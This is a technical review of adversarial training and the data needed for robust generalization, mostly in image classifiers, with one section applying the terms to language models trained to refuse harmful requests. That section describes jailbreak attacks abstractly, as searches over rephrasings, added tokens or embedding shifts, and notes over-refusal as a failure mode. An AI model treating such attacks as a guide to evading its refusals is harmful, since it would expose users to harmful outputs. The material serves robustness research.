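# Robust overfitting and the data needed for adversarially robust generalization, from image classifiers to language models

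## Adversarial training and the three ways robustness can fail to generalize

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when somebody deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The main method for improving it is adversarial training, in which the network trains on altered pictures instead of the originals. The resulting network can withstand attacks on nearly all of its training pictures but only about half of new ones. Sometimes its robustness on new pictures declines as training continues, which researchers call robust overfitting. A similar worry applies to language models trained to refuse harmful requests, since developers can't train them on every request and every trick of phrasing.

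### Adversarial examples and the perturbation set

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described the problem in image networks and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly, and for every network and every sample they studied, they found one that a person could hardly see. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network still classified 51% of the digits correctly when noise made them barely readable, but it classified none of the adversarial versions correctly.

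Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny changes to an image can matter so much because their effects add up. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and the weights have average size $m$. An attacker who shifts every value by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with $m = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$ the sum changes by about 4.8, even though each value changes by only about 3% of its range.

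A claim of robustness means little until one fixes what the attacker may do. The perturbation set, written $\Delta$, is the collection of allowed changes $\delta$. The usual choice for images is

$$\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

which lets the attacker shift every pixel value by at most $\epsilon$ and nothing more. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, $\epsilon$ is usually 8/255. The set is a convenience. A slightly rotated photograph shows the same object and lies well outside it.

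### The min-max objective and one step of an attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $x$ a picture, $y$ its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution that pictures come from, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed change to the picture, and is called the robust loss. The outer minimum is over the weights, which the trainer chooses to keep the robust loss low.

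For each batch of pictures, adversarial training runs an attack, then updates the weights as though the altered pictures were the training data. By Danskin's theorem, this update points downhill on the robust loss if the functions involved are smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Real networks satisfy neither condition, so the case for the procedure is empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training pictures fall steadily.

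The attack they used is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Each step computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has left the perturbation set:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y))\big).$$

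Suppose a picture has two pixels with values 100 and 60 on the 0–255 scale, and let $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$. Earlier steps have brought the perturbation to $(+7, -3)$, and the gradient of the loss at the altered picture $(107, 57)$ is $(0.02, -0.05)$. The gradient's signs are $(+1, -1)$, so the next step changes the perturbation to $(+9, -5)$. The first entry exceeds 8, so clipping reduces the perturbation to $(+8, -5)$. The picture is now $(108, 55)$. The first pixel has moved by 1 and the second by 2, so the loss has risen by roughly $0.02 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.12$. The following step uses the gradient at this new point.

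A linear classifier doesn't need these repeated steps. The most harmful direction is the same everywhere, so one step of size $\epsilon$ reaches the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a single step with $\epsilon = 0.25$, on pixel values between 0 and 1, raised a logistic regression's error in distinguishing 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the image changes, and nobody can be sure that PGD has found the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence that PGD finds the worst change, or close to it, though they grant that isolated worse points could exist.

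A published robust accuracy is always measured under a particular attack, so the true worst-case accuracy can be lower but not higher. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained scored 87.3% on unmodified test images, 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD.

### Robust risk on the training set and in the population

The formula above averages over all pictures that the distribution could produce, which no one can compute. Training works with $n$ examples. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, write the two averages side by side. In the notation used here, the population robust risk and the empirical robust risk are

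$$\widetilde{R}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big], \qquad \widetilde{R}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(f(x_i+\delta),y_i).$$

The robust generalization gap is the difference $\widetilde{R}(f) - \widetilde{R}_n(f)$. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) uses the same definition. Removing the maximum from each robust risk gives the ordinary risks $R(f)$ and $R_n(f)$, whose difference is the ordinary generalization gap. If the loss counts mistakes, $\widetilde{R}(f)$ is the robust error, which is the probability that at least one allowed change to a randomly drawn picture produces a wrong answer.

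An adversary may leave an input unchanged, so a network's robust risk is never below its standard risk. This holds both on the training set and in the population, so it doesn't determine whether the gap between training and population risk is larger for robust risk or for standard risk.

### Three claims that need not go together

Papers make three claims using these quantities, and the claims are easy to confuse because they all seem to lead to the same conclusion on CIFAR-10.

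The gap claim is that training and test performance differ more under attack, so that $\widetilde{R} - \widetilde{R}_n$ is larger than $R - R_n$. For a CIFAR-10 network under PGD adversarial training, Yin and colleagues cite a robust accuracy of about 96% on the training set and 47% on the test set, a much wider gap than ordinary training leaves. The size of the gap depends on the data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, reproduced the large gap on CIFAR-10 but found a rather small one on MNIST, where robust test accuracy reached about 90%.

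The claim about data concerns sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Reaching a given robust accuracy takes at least as many examples as reaching the same standard accuracy, because robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for a simple artificial distribution, the ratio of robust to standard sample complexity can grow with the number of input dimensions.

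The late-decline claim is that robust test accuracy falls between an earlier and a later point in the same training run, even though robust training accuracy is still rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) observed this on CIFAR-10 in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

The invented figures below show how the claims differ. Each dataset comes in two sizes. The standard columns describe a network after ordinary training, and the robust columns describe one after adversarial training on the same examples. Robust training accuracy rises throughout every run. All entries are accuracies in percent.

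| Dataset | Training examples | Standard, train | Standard, test | Robust, train | Robust, test (end) | Robust, test (best epoch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: larger gap only | 1,000 | 100 | 78 | 98 | 60 | 60 |
| | 10,000 | 100 | 94 | 97 | 82 | 82 |
| B: more data only | 1,000 | 100 | 82 | 94 | 76 | 76 |
| | 10,000 | 99 | 92 | 90 | 83 | 83 |
| C: late decline only | 1,000 | 100 | 75 | 97 | 72 | 74 |
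| | 10,000 | 100 | 87 | 94 | 81 | 85 |

Suppose the target is 80% test accuracy. On dataset A, the robust gap is larger than the standard gap (38 points against 22 with the smaller training set, and 15 against 6 with the larger), but standard and robust accuracy both pass the target at 10,000 examples, and neither declines late in training. On dataset B, the two gaps are equal at each size (18 points, then 7), but standard accuracy reaches 80% with 1,000 examples, while robust accuracy needs 10,000. On dataset C, the gaps are again equal and both kinds of accuracy need 10,000 examples to reach the target, but robust test accuracy drops from 85% to 81% by the end of training.

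The conclusions from the table depend on the chosen target and size steps. With a target of 70%, dataset A would also satisfy the data claim, and with finer steps in size the two sample counts would rarely be equal. A data claim therefore always needs a stated target, and the size of a gap is not enough to determine how many more examples would close it.

The distinction also matters for choosing a remedy. Stopping at the best epoch fixes the problem on dataset C without more data, but it does not help on A or B. A small robust gap also means little by itself. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust gap of about zero, because no perturbation can change its output and it performs equally badly on training and new images. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image.

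### Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure

A PGD attack of $N$ steps makes training roughly $N$ times slower, which is a strong reason to train against a single step instead. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image. Training with it cut their MNIST network's error from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they measured that error with the same single-step attack. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way at large $\epsilon$ had no robustness against PGD.

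Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), a reasonably robust network drops to 0% accuracy under PGD on its own training images. On CIFAR-10, their FGSM-trained network ended with 85.18% standard accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Starting the single step from a random point inside the perturbation set raised robust accuracy to 44.01%, and a slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. With a step of 16/255, robust accuracy fell to zero again. They say the repaired method is as effective as PGD training, which slightly overstates the result, since PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69%.

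Their tentative explanation is that the weak attack lacks variety. A single full step from the original image changes each pixel by exactly $+\epsilon$, $-\epsilon$ or nothing, so the network can become robust only to those changes. Consistent with this, PGD attacks on the collapsed networks tended to settle on intermediate values.

In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under a strong attack falls while accuracy under a weak one rises. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows a run in which, around epoch 13, test accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack suddenly falls while accuracy under FGSM jumps on both training and test pictures. The network generalizes to new pictures but not from the weak attack to the strong one. In robust overfitting the attack stays the same and the pictures change, so, as Rice and colleagues point out, no check on the training set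 can reveal it. By contrast, a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training data reveals catastrophic overfitting at once. Avoiding catastrophic overfitting does not prevent robust overfitting. With a step short enough to rule out the collapse, robust test error still climbed from 53.7% to 59.8% during FGSM training. Work on low-compute adversarial training still treats the collapse as the main problem to solve, and *SORA* (2026) keeps plain FGSM training as a baseline for that reason.

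### The same terms for a language model

For a language model trained to refuse, the input is a harmful request, meaning one its developers want it to turn down (benchmarks also call this a behaviour), and the correct output is a refusal. The attacker uses a jailbreak attack, which rewrites the request or adds to it to try to make the model comply. *MixAT* (2025) writes this as the inner maximum, a search among the permitted versions of the request for the one that makes a chosen harmful answer most probable. The permitted versions may be rephrasings, strings of added tokens (the word fragments that the model reads), or small shifts in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Only the embedding shifts have a radius $\epsilon$ as images do. For text, the perturbation set is in practice whatever the chosen attacks can reach, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous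 Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) notes that searching it during training takes a lot of computation. Continuous adversarial training avoids that search by perturbing embeddings. The version by Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), combines a loss on attacked harmful requests with a loss on ordinary useful answers. Without something like the second loss, training could produce a model that refuses everything, like a classifier that always gives the same answer. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. The equivalent of robust error is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of such attacks, reports this rate for each attack, and in one of its tables the rates for its own adversarially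 trained model, R2D2, range from 0% to 10%. New test material can therefore be a held-out request, a held-out attack (a kind of attack absent from training), or both.

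## 2018: a proof that robust classifiers can need far more data

The wide gap on CIFAR-10 led Schmidt and colleagues to ask whether the dataset was too small. No published network at the time did better than their network's 47% robust test accuracy. The same network classified about 87% of unmodified test images correctly, so most of its errors occurred only under attack.

Most work on defences had assumed that a dataset large enough for good standard accuracy is also large enough for robust accuracy. This is hard to check on photographs, because nobody knows the distribution they come from or how well the best possible classifier would do. Schmidt and colleagues instead studied two artificial distributions, simple enough that they could work out how many examples each kind of accuracy requires.

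### The Gaussian model: one example is enough without an attack

The Gaussian model has two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, whose inputs scatter around two opposite points, $\mu$ and $-\mu$. An input with label $y$ is

$$x = y\mu + \sigma g,$$

where $g$ is random noise, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution in each of $d$ coordinates, and $\sigma$ sets its size. The vector $\mu$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical coordinate of it is about 1. The learner knows all of this except $\mu$. The noise can be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. When $d$ is large, the noise in any single coordinate swamps the signal, and a classifier succeeds only by adding up a great many weak hints.

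Under these conditions, a single training example $(x_1, y_1)$ is enough for a standard error of at most 1% with high probability. The learner uses the weights $w = y_1 x_1$ and predicts the sign of the weighted sum $\langle w, x\rangle$. The weights are mostly noise, but this noise is independent of the noise in a new input, so it largely cancels in the sum. The small contributions from $\mu$ all have the same sign, so they add up.

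An attack undoes this cancellation by shifting every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score (the weighted sum times the correct label). The score falls by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so every noisy weight adds to the drop.

How many examples repair the damage? Let the learner average $n$ examples, each multiplied by its label, and scale the result to length 1. The average score of a new input is then about

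$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}},$$

and the attack can lower it by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. For small $\epsilon$, the score survives once $n$ exceeds roughly $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2$ proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, this is of order $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

Suppose the inputs have 10,000 coordinates, every coordinate of $\mu$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma = 5$. With one training example, new inputs have an average score of 19.6 and a standard deviation of 5, so the error without an attack is about 0.004%. An attack with $\epsilon = 0.25$ lowers every score by almost 20, which brings the average just below zero and the robust error to about 53%. With two training examples, the average score before the attack rises to 27.2, the attack still lowers scores by about 20, and the robust error is about 7%. With four examples, the robust error is about 0.03%.

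Schmidt and colleagues prove a version of this with explicit constants. If $\sigma$ is at most $d^{1/4}/32$ and $\epsilon$ is between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, then $64\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples suffice for a robust error of 1%. Against attacks with smaller $\epsilon$, one example is still enough.

### Why no learning algorithm can do much better

Averaging might just be a poor method, and a cleverer one might manage with fewer examples. The main theorem of the paper rules this out. Suppose that $\mu$ is itself random, with every coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution, and that $\sigma$ is a constant times $d^{1/4}$. Then every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$ whenever

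$$n \le c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d},$$

where $c$ is a constant. A classifier that always gives the same answer also has a robust error of one half, so below this number of examples the learner might as well not have trained.

The proof starts from what the examples reveal about $\mu$. Multiplying each example by its label gives $n$ noisy copies of $\mu$, with average $\bar z$. By Bayes' rule, the learner's knowledge of $\mu$ after seeing them is a normal distribution centred on

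$$\hat\mu = \frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}\,\bar z .$$

When $n$ is much smaller than $\sigma^2$, the fraction in front is tiny, so the best estimate of every coordinate is close to zero. For example, with $\sigma = 10$ and four examples, a coordinate that averages 5 in the training data has an estimate of only $5 \times 4/104 \approx 0.19$, because an average that large is much more likely to come from noise than from $\mu$.

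Given the training data, a new input with label $y$ follows a normal distribution centred on $y\hat\mu$, with the same spread for both labels. The attacker subtracts $\hat\mu$ from every positive input and adds it to every negative one, which gives both classes the same distribution, centred on zero. A classifier that answers $+1$ on a share $p$ of that distribution gets a share $p$ of the positive inputs right and a share $1-p$ of the negative ones, so its average accuracy over the two classes is one half whatever $p$ is.

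The attacker can do this only if no coordinate of $\hat\mu$ is larger than $\epsilon$. Over random draws of $\mu$ and of the examples, each coordinate of $\hat\mu$ is normal with variance $n/(n+\sigma^2)$, and the largest of $d$ such values is very unlikely to exceed $2\sqrt{2\log d}$ standard deviations. The shift is therefore almost always within the perturbation set if

$$n \le \frac{\epsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\log d},$$

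and putting in $\sigma^2 \propto \sqrt{d}$ gives the theorem.

The argument applies to any method of learning a classifier, so neither a larger network nor unlimited computing time would help. A learner that knew $\mu$ could easily classify robustly, so it lacks only information about $\mu$. More examples provide that information, and later work on the same model showed that some of them can be unlabeled.

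The attack in the proof uses one shift per class, computed from the training data alone, and the same shifts defeat whatever classifier any algorithm produces. Schmidt and colleagues connect this with the observation that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. They point out that moving the class centres by $\hat\mu$ would cause the same errors without an attacker at test time, so their lower bound also covers a small, badly chosen change in the data distribution.

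However, the theorem concerns an average over all possible $\mu$, so an algorithm that starts with a good guess about $\mu$ could succeed with fewer examples. Schmidt and colleagues note that convolutional layers already build some knowledge about pictures into a network. They suggest that building in more might help robustness, although the usual advice is to let the network learn such knowledge from data.

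### From small pictures to large ones

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 input values, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, which is 49 times as many. The sufficient number of examples, $64\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, grows with the square root of the dimension, so at a fixed $\epsilon$ it becomes 7 times as large. At $\epsilon = 1/4$, it rises from about 222 to about 1,552, while one example still gives a standard error of 1%. The lower bound grows by a factor of only about 4.7 because of the logarithm.

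These counts are not estimates for real photographs. At the noise level for which Schmidt and colleagues prove the sufficient number of examples, their explicit lower bound is far below one example for both values of $d$, so it rules out no training set size. The bound is useful for showing how fast the required number of examples grows when $d$ is very large.

The growth rate also depends on an assumption about noise. The data requirement depends mainly on $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, and $\sqrt{d}$ appears only because the model lets the noise variance grow with $\sqrt{d}$, which is roughly the most noise at which one example still gives good standard accuracy. If the noise stayed the same while the picture grew, the requirement would hardly change. Schmidt and colleagues concede that real image datasets may have much less noise than their model. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are also strongly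 correlated, whereas the model gives every coordinate independent noise. The factor of seven is best read as the model's prediction if larger pictures are also noisier in the way it assumes.

### The Bernoulli model: when rounding removes the cost

Robust training works well on MNIST, where most pixels are almost fully black or white. To see whether this matters, Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second distribution, the Bernoulli model, in which every coordinate is exactly $+1$ or $-1$. The two classes have opposite templates, and each coordinate of an input matches its class template with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$.

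As in the Gaussian model, one example is enough to reach a standard error of 1% if $\tau$ is at least a constant times $d^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 coordinates, it is enough for each coordinate to match its template 62.5% of the time.

Linear classifiers again need far more data to be robust. When $\epsilon$ and $\tau$ are both of order $d^{-1/4}$, they need on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor. Once $\epsilon$ exceeds $3\tau$, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however much data it trains on.

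The classifier no longer needs extra data if it replaces each coordinate with its sign before computing the weighted sum. An attacker with $\epsilon = 0.9$ can turn a $+1$ into 0.1, but taking the sign turns it back into $+1$. For any $\epsilon$ below 1, the classifier therefore recovers the original input exactly, and one training example gives a robust error of 1%, the same as without an attack. Taking signs can't remove the need for extra data in the Gaussian model, where the lower bound also covers non-linear classifiers. Inputs in that model can take any real value, so an attacked input looks just like an ordinary one.

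The number of examples needed for standard accuracy therefore doesn't determine the number needed for robust accuracy. The two models require the same number for standard accuracy, but their requirements for robust accuracy differ by a factor that grows with dimension. Whether rounding helps depends on the perturbation set as well as on the data. It wouldn't stop an attacker who could flip a few coordinates from $+1$ to $-1$, because a flipped coordinate is already a legitimate value.

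### Training on smaller subsets of real pictures

To see whether real data behave similarly, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits. They kept the classes balanced and made each larger subset contain the smaller ones. They measured accuracy against 20-step PGD and, for each subset size and test-time attack strength, reported the best result over several training attack strengths and network sizes. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more training images than reaching the same standard accuracy.

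Only the size of the difference is informative, because the direction of that result was never in doubt. The paper shows the size only in plotted curves and doesn't fit a growth rate, so the experiments neither confirm nor contradict the square root in the theorem.

SVHN provides the best evidence because it is large enough for the curves to flatten. Standard accuracy peaked with far fewer images than robust accuracy did, and over a wide range of dataset sizes, extra data barely improved standard accuracy but still improved robustness. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. In 2018 no known method passed 50% robust accuracy on it, even against a mild attack, so the curve couldn't show how much data would be enough. The suggestion that CIFAR-10 is too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly was a reasonable guess at the time, but testing it required more images than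 the dataset has.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the lesson of the Bernoulli model more directly. They replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, which outputs zero for any pixel value below a cutoff, so that small changes to a black pixel have no effect. The network then needed significantly fewer training pictures to become robust. Against attacks of $\epsilon = 0.1$, on pixel values between 0 and 1, the modified network came close to the best results then known, with no other change to the network or its training. The original network could have learned such a layer by itself, so the change added correct knowledge about the data rather than capacity. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels are not close to black and white.

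### Sharper rates for Gaussian data

The lower bound assumes a random $\mu$, equal and independent noise in every coordinate, and classes that lie far apart relative to the noise. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, dropped all three assumptions. They also allowed a much broader family of perturbation sets, including those that limit the total length of the change as well as those that limit the change in each coordinate.

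They measure excess robust error, the amount by which a learned classifier's robust error exceeds the lowest that any classifier could achieve. Let $z$ be the allowed shift that brings $\mu$ closest to the origin, and measure distances in units of the noise. If $r$ is twice the distance that remains, so that $r = 2\|\mu - z\|$, then the best achievable excess robust error is about

$$e^{-r^2/8}\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

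The upper and lower bounds both match this formula up to less important factors. Ordinary classification follows the same formula with $2\|\mu\|$ in place of $r$. So robust classification is about as hard to learn as ordinary classification of two classes after the attack has moved their centres closer together.

The dimension enters both formulas as $d/n$, and the robust rate is worse because the attack reduces the effective distance between the classes. If the attacker can move an input by a total length of at most $\epsilon$, and the noise has unit size, the robust rate is worse by a factor of about $e^{\epsilon\|\mu\| - \epsilon^2/2}$. For class centres at distance 4 from the origin, the factor is about 2.6 at $\epsilon = 0.25$, 33 at $\epsilon = 1$ and 400 at $\epsilon = 2$. The ratio of robust to standard data requirements therefore varies even within the Gaussian family. Dan and colleagues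 show that the slowdown can be a constant factor when $\epsilon$ is small compared with $1/\|\mu\|$, and can grow exponentially with $d$ when both $\epsilon$ and $\|\mu\|$ are large.

How the signal is spread over the coordinates also matters. One example in the paper compares a class centre at $(6, 0, \dots, 0)$ with one whose coordinates all equal $6/\sqrt{d}$. Without an attack, the two problems are equally easy. If the attacker may shift every coordinate by $6/\sqrt{d}$, the spread-out signal vanishes, and no classifier can beat random guessing, however much data it is trained on. The concentrated signal loses almost nothing when $d$ is large.

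Dan and colleagues also found that, as its training set grows, the averaging classifier from 2018 converges to the best standard classifier, which is generally not the best robust one. When the attacker may shift each coordinate by $\epsilon$ and the noise is equal and independent, the best robust classifier gives no weight to any coordinate whose class mean is at most $\epsilon$, because the attacker can cancel that mean. The averaging classifier still gives those coordinates weight. Dan and colleagues ran a simulation with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 50 coordinates, 49 of which had a mean of exactly 0.1. As the training set grew to 12,800 examples, the averaging classifier's excess robust error levelled off above zero. Their own method estimates the centre and the noise, subtracts the most harmful allowed shift from the estimated centre, then computes the weights. Its excess robust error tends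 to zero. These results don't contradict the 2018 theorem, which guarantees a robust error of 1% in a low-noise setting, not the best possible error.

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) continues this line of work by deriving optimal robust classifiers for two and three Gaussian classes of unequal size.

### Classes with room between them

Gaussian classes always overlap a little, and an attack makes them overlap more. Even the best possible robust classifier therefore makes more mistakes than the best possible standard one, which is part of the robust learner's difficulty in these models. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, objected that the classes in many real tasks are well separated. They asked whether robustness still requires extra data when some linear classifier makes no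 mistakes, even under attack.

How much more data a robust classifier needs depends on the gap between the classes. Suppose a straight corridor separates two groups of points in a plane, and an attacker can move any point by a distance $r$. If the corridor is exactly $2r$ wide, only the line down its middle is fully robust. To find that line, the learner must locate both edges of the corridor. This requires training points close to the edges, and the number needed grows with the dimension. For standard accuracy alone, any line that stays inside the corridor is enough, even if it is tilted or off-centre.

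For this tight case, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for every learning algorithm there is a distribution on which its expected robust error is at least a constant times $d/n$. On the same distribution, the classifier that keeps the greatest distance from the training points has a standard error of at most a constant times $1/n$, in any dimension. The two errors differ by a factor of order $d$, larger than the $\sqrt{d}$ of 2018. The best achievable robust and standard errors are both zero, so a difference between those can't explain the gap.

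When the corridor between the classes is wider, robust learning no longer needs the extra data. If a margin $\gamma$ remains on each side after the attacker moves the points, $n$ examples are enough to achieve a robust error of order $\Delta^2/(\gamma^2 n)$, where $\Delta$ is the diameter of the data. This bound does not depend on the dimension, and doubling $\gamma$ cuts it to a quarter. The method is close to the simplest form of adversarial training. It goes through the examples once, gives each the most harmful allowed shift, and adds the shifted example, multiplied by its label, to the weights whenever the current weights misclassify it.

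Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that any discussion of how much data robustness needs should include the separation between classes, and their argument seems right. It is harder to apply to photographs, because their main results concern linear classifiers, and no linear classifier comes close to separating the classes of CIFAR-10. Even when classes lie far apart in pixel space, the boundary between them can be so intricate that a network needs many examples to find it. Bounds that hold for every distribution don't require choosing a model of the data, but they describe the worst case.

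### When more data widens a gap

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, found that more training data can widen a gap between robust and standard classifiers in the same Gaussian model. This gap is the difference in loss on unmodified inputs between a classifier trained with the attack and one trained without it. It is different from the robust generalization gap. The earlier results, by contrast, suggest that a robust learner with enough data catches up as far as the distribution allows.

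If the attack strength $\epsilon$ exceeds every coordinate of the signal $\mu$, the gap widens with every added example and approaches a positive limit. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than every non-zero coordinate, the gap widens at first and later shrinks to zero. It widens for longer when $\epsilon$ is closer to the signal. For a single coordinate with mean 1 and noise 2, the theorem guarantees that the gap widens up to about 6 examples at $\epsilon = 0.5$, 18 at $\epsilon = 0.9$ and 37 at $\epsilon = 0.99$. Chen and colleagues prove similar results for the Bernoulli model and observe the same pattern in experiments with a simple linear regression.

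Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied the related question of whether more data always improves an adversarially trained model. They distinguish three regimes by the strength of the attack. More data helps against a weak attack and hurts against a strong one. Against a medium attack, the test loss can fall, rise and fall again as the training set grows, a pattern called double descent.

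An example with one coordinate shows how more data can do harm in the setting that Chen and colleagues study. Their loss is the negative of the score, with a cap on the size of each weight. Under this loss, adversarial training gives a coordinate its full weight if its average over the training data is larger than $\epsilon$ in size, and no weight otherwise. Suppose the true mean is 1, the noise has standard deviation 2, and $\epsilon = 1.5$. With one training example, the classifier weights the coordinate in the correct direction about 40% of the time, weights it in the wrong direction about 11% of the time, and otherwise drops it. With 100 examples, the average is almost always near 1, so the classifier drops the coordinate more than 99% of the time. A classifier trained without the attack would almost always weight it in the correct direction. The extra data therefore raises the adversarially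 trained classifier's standard loss, because the coordinate is useful on unmodified inputs, but lowers its robust loss, because an attacker can push the coordinate's average from 1 to $-0.5$.

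## Learning theory since 2018: bounds that hold for any distribution

The Gaussian and Bernoulli results each assume a particular distribution. Statistical learning theory instead provides guarantees that hold for every distribution. These guarantees bound the number of training examples a learner needs before its error is close to the lowest in a fixed set of classifiers, called the hypothesis class. Leslie Valiant introduced this approach in 1984 as PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct".

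### VC dimension with and without an attacker

Without an attacker, the number of examples needed depends on the class's VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they can't split the corners of a square in every way, because no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. No other set of four points works either, so lines have VC dimension 3. In $d$ dimensions, the equivalent classifiers are halfspaces, which divide the space with one flat boundary and have VC dimension $d+1$. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) recounts the classical result that the upper and lower bounds on the number of examples are both linear in the VC dimension.

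Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, adapted this theory to attacked inputs. If a classifier gives both answers somewhere in an input's perturbation set, the attacker can always pick the wrong one, so they treat the classifier's output there as a third value, "always wrong". They then count patterns of errors instead of patterns of labels. The adversarial VC dimension is the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which the class can produce every combination of robust errors and robust successes. If this number is $A$, then on the order of

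$$\frac{A\log(A/\eta)}{\eta^2}$$

examples are enough, with high probability, to come within $\eta$ of the best robust error in the class. The learner only has to pick the classifier with the lowest robust error on the training set, a method called robust empirical risk minimization. Adversarial training is an approximate version of it.

For halfspaces, the adversarial VC dimension is still $d+1$ under the usual perturbation sets. A halfspace withstands an attack of size $\epsilon$ on an example if the example is on the correct side of the boundary and more than $\epsilon$ from it. With suitably scaled weights, this distance is a linear function of the $d+1$ numbers that define the halfspace. The attack subtracts the same constant from every distance, which does not let the class produce all error patterns on more than $d+1$ examples. The dimension drops by one if the attacker may move inputs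 any distance along some direction, because useful classifiers must then ignore that direction.

The result is compatible with the Gaussian lower bound of 2018. The VC bound gives enough examples for the hardest distribution, about the same number with and without an attack. On an easy distribution, a standard learner can need far fewer examples than that while a robust learner does not. For halfspaces on CIFAR-10 pictures, $A$ is 3,073, and with $\eta = 0.1$ the formula gives about 3.2 million examples before its unknown constant. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the bound gives no useful guarantee there for either robust or standard learning. Yin and colleagues also point out that an unchanged VC dimension does not explain why robustness generalizes poorly in practice.

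For other classes, an attack can raise the VC dimension without limit. Cullina and colleagues consider points with whole-number coordinates and classifiers that answer $+1$ at one chosen point and $-1$ everywhere else. No classifier answers $+1$ at two points, so the VC dimension is 1. The attacker can change each coordinate by at most 1, and a classifier fails on an input labeled $-1$ if the attacker can move that input to the chosen point. Consider the inputs $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ in the plane, both labeled $-1$. A classifier whose chosen point is $(0,0)$ fails on both inputs, $(0,1)$ only on $(-1,1)$, $(1,0)$ only on $(1,-1)$, and $(1,1)$ on neither. All four error patterns occur, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least 2. In $d$ dimensions, the same construction gives at least $d$.

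### Rademacher complexity and the extra term for linear classifiers

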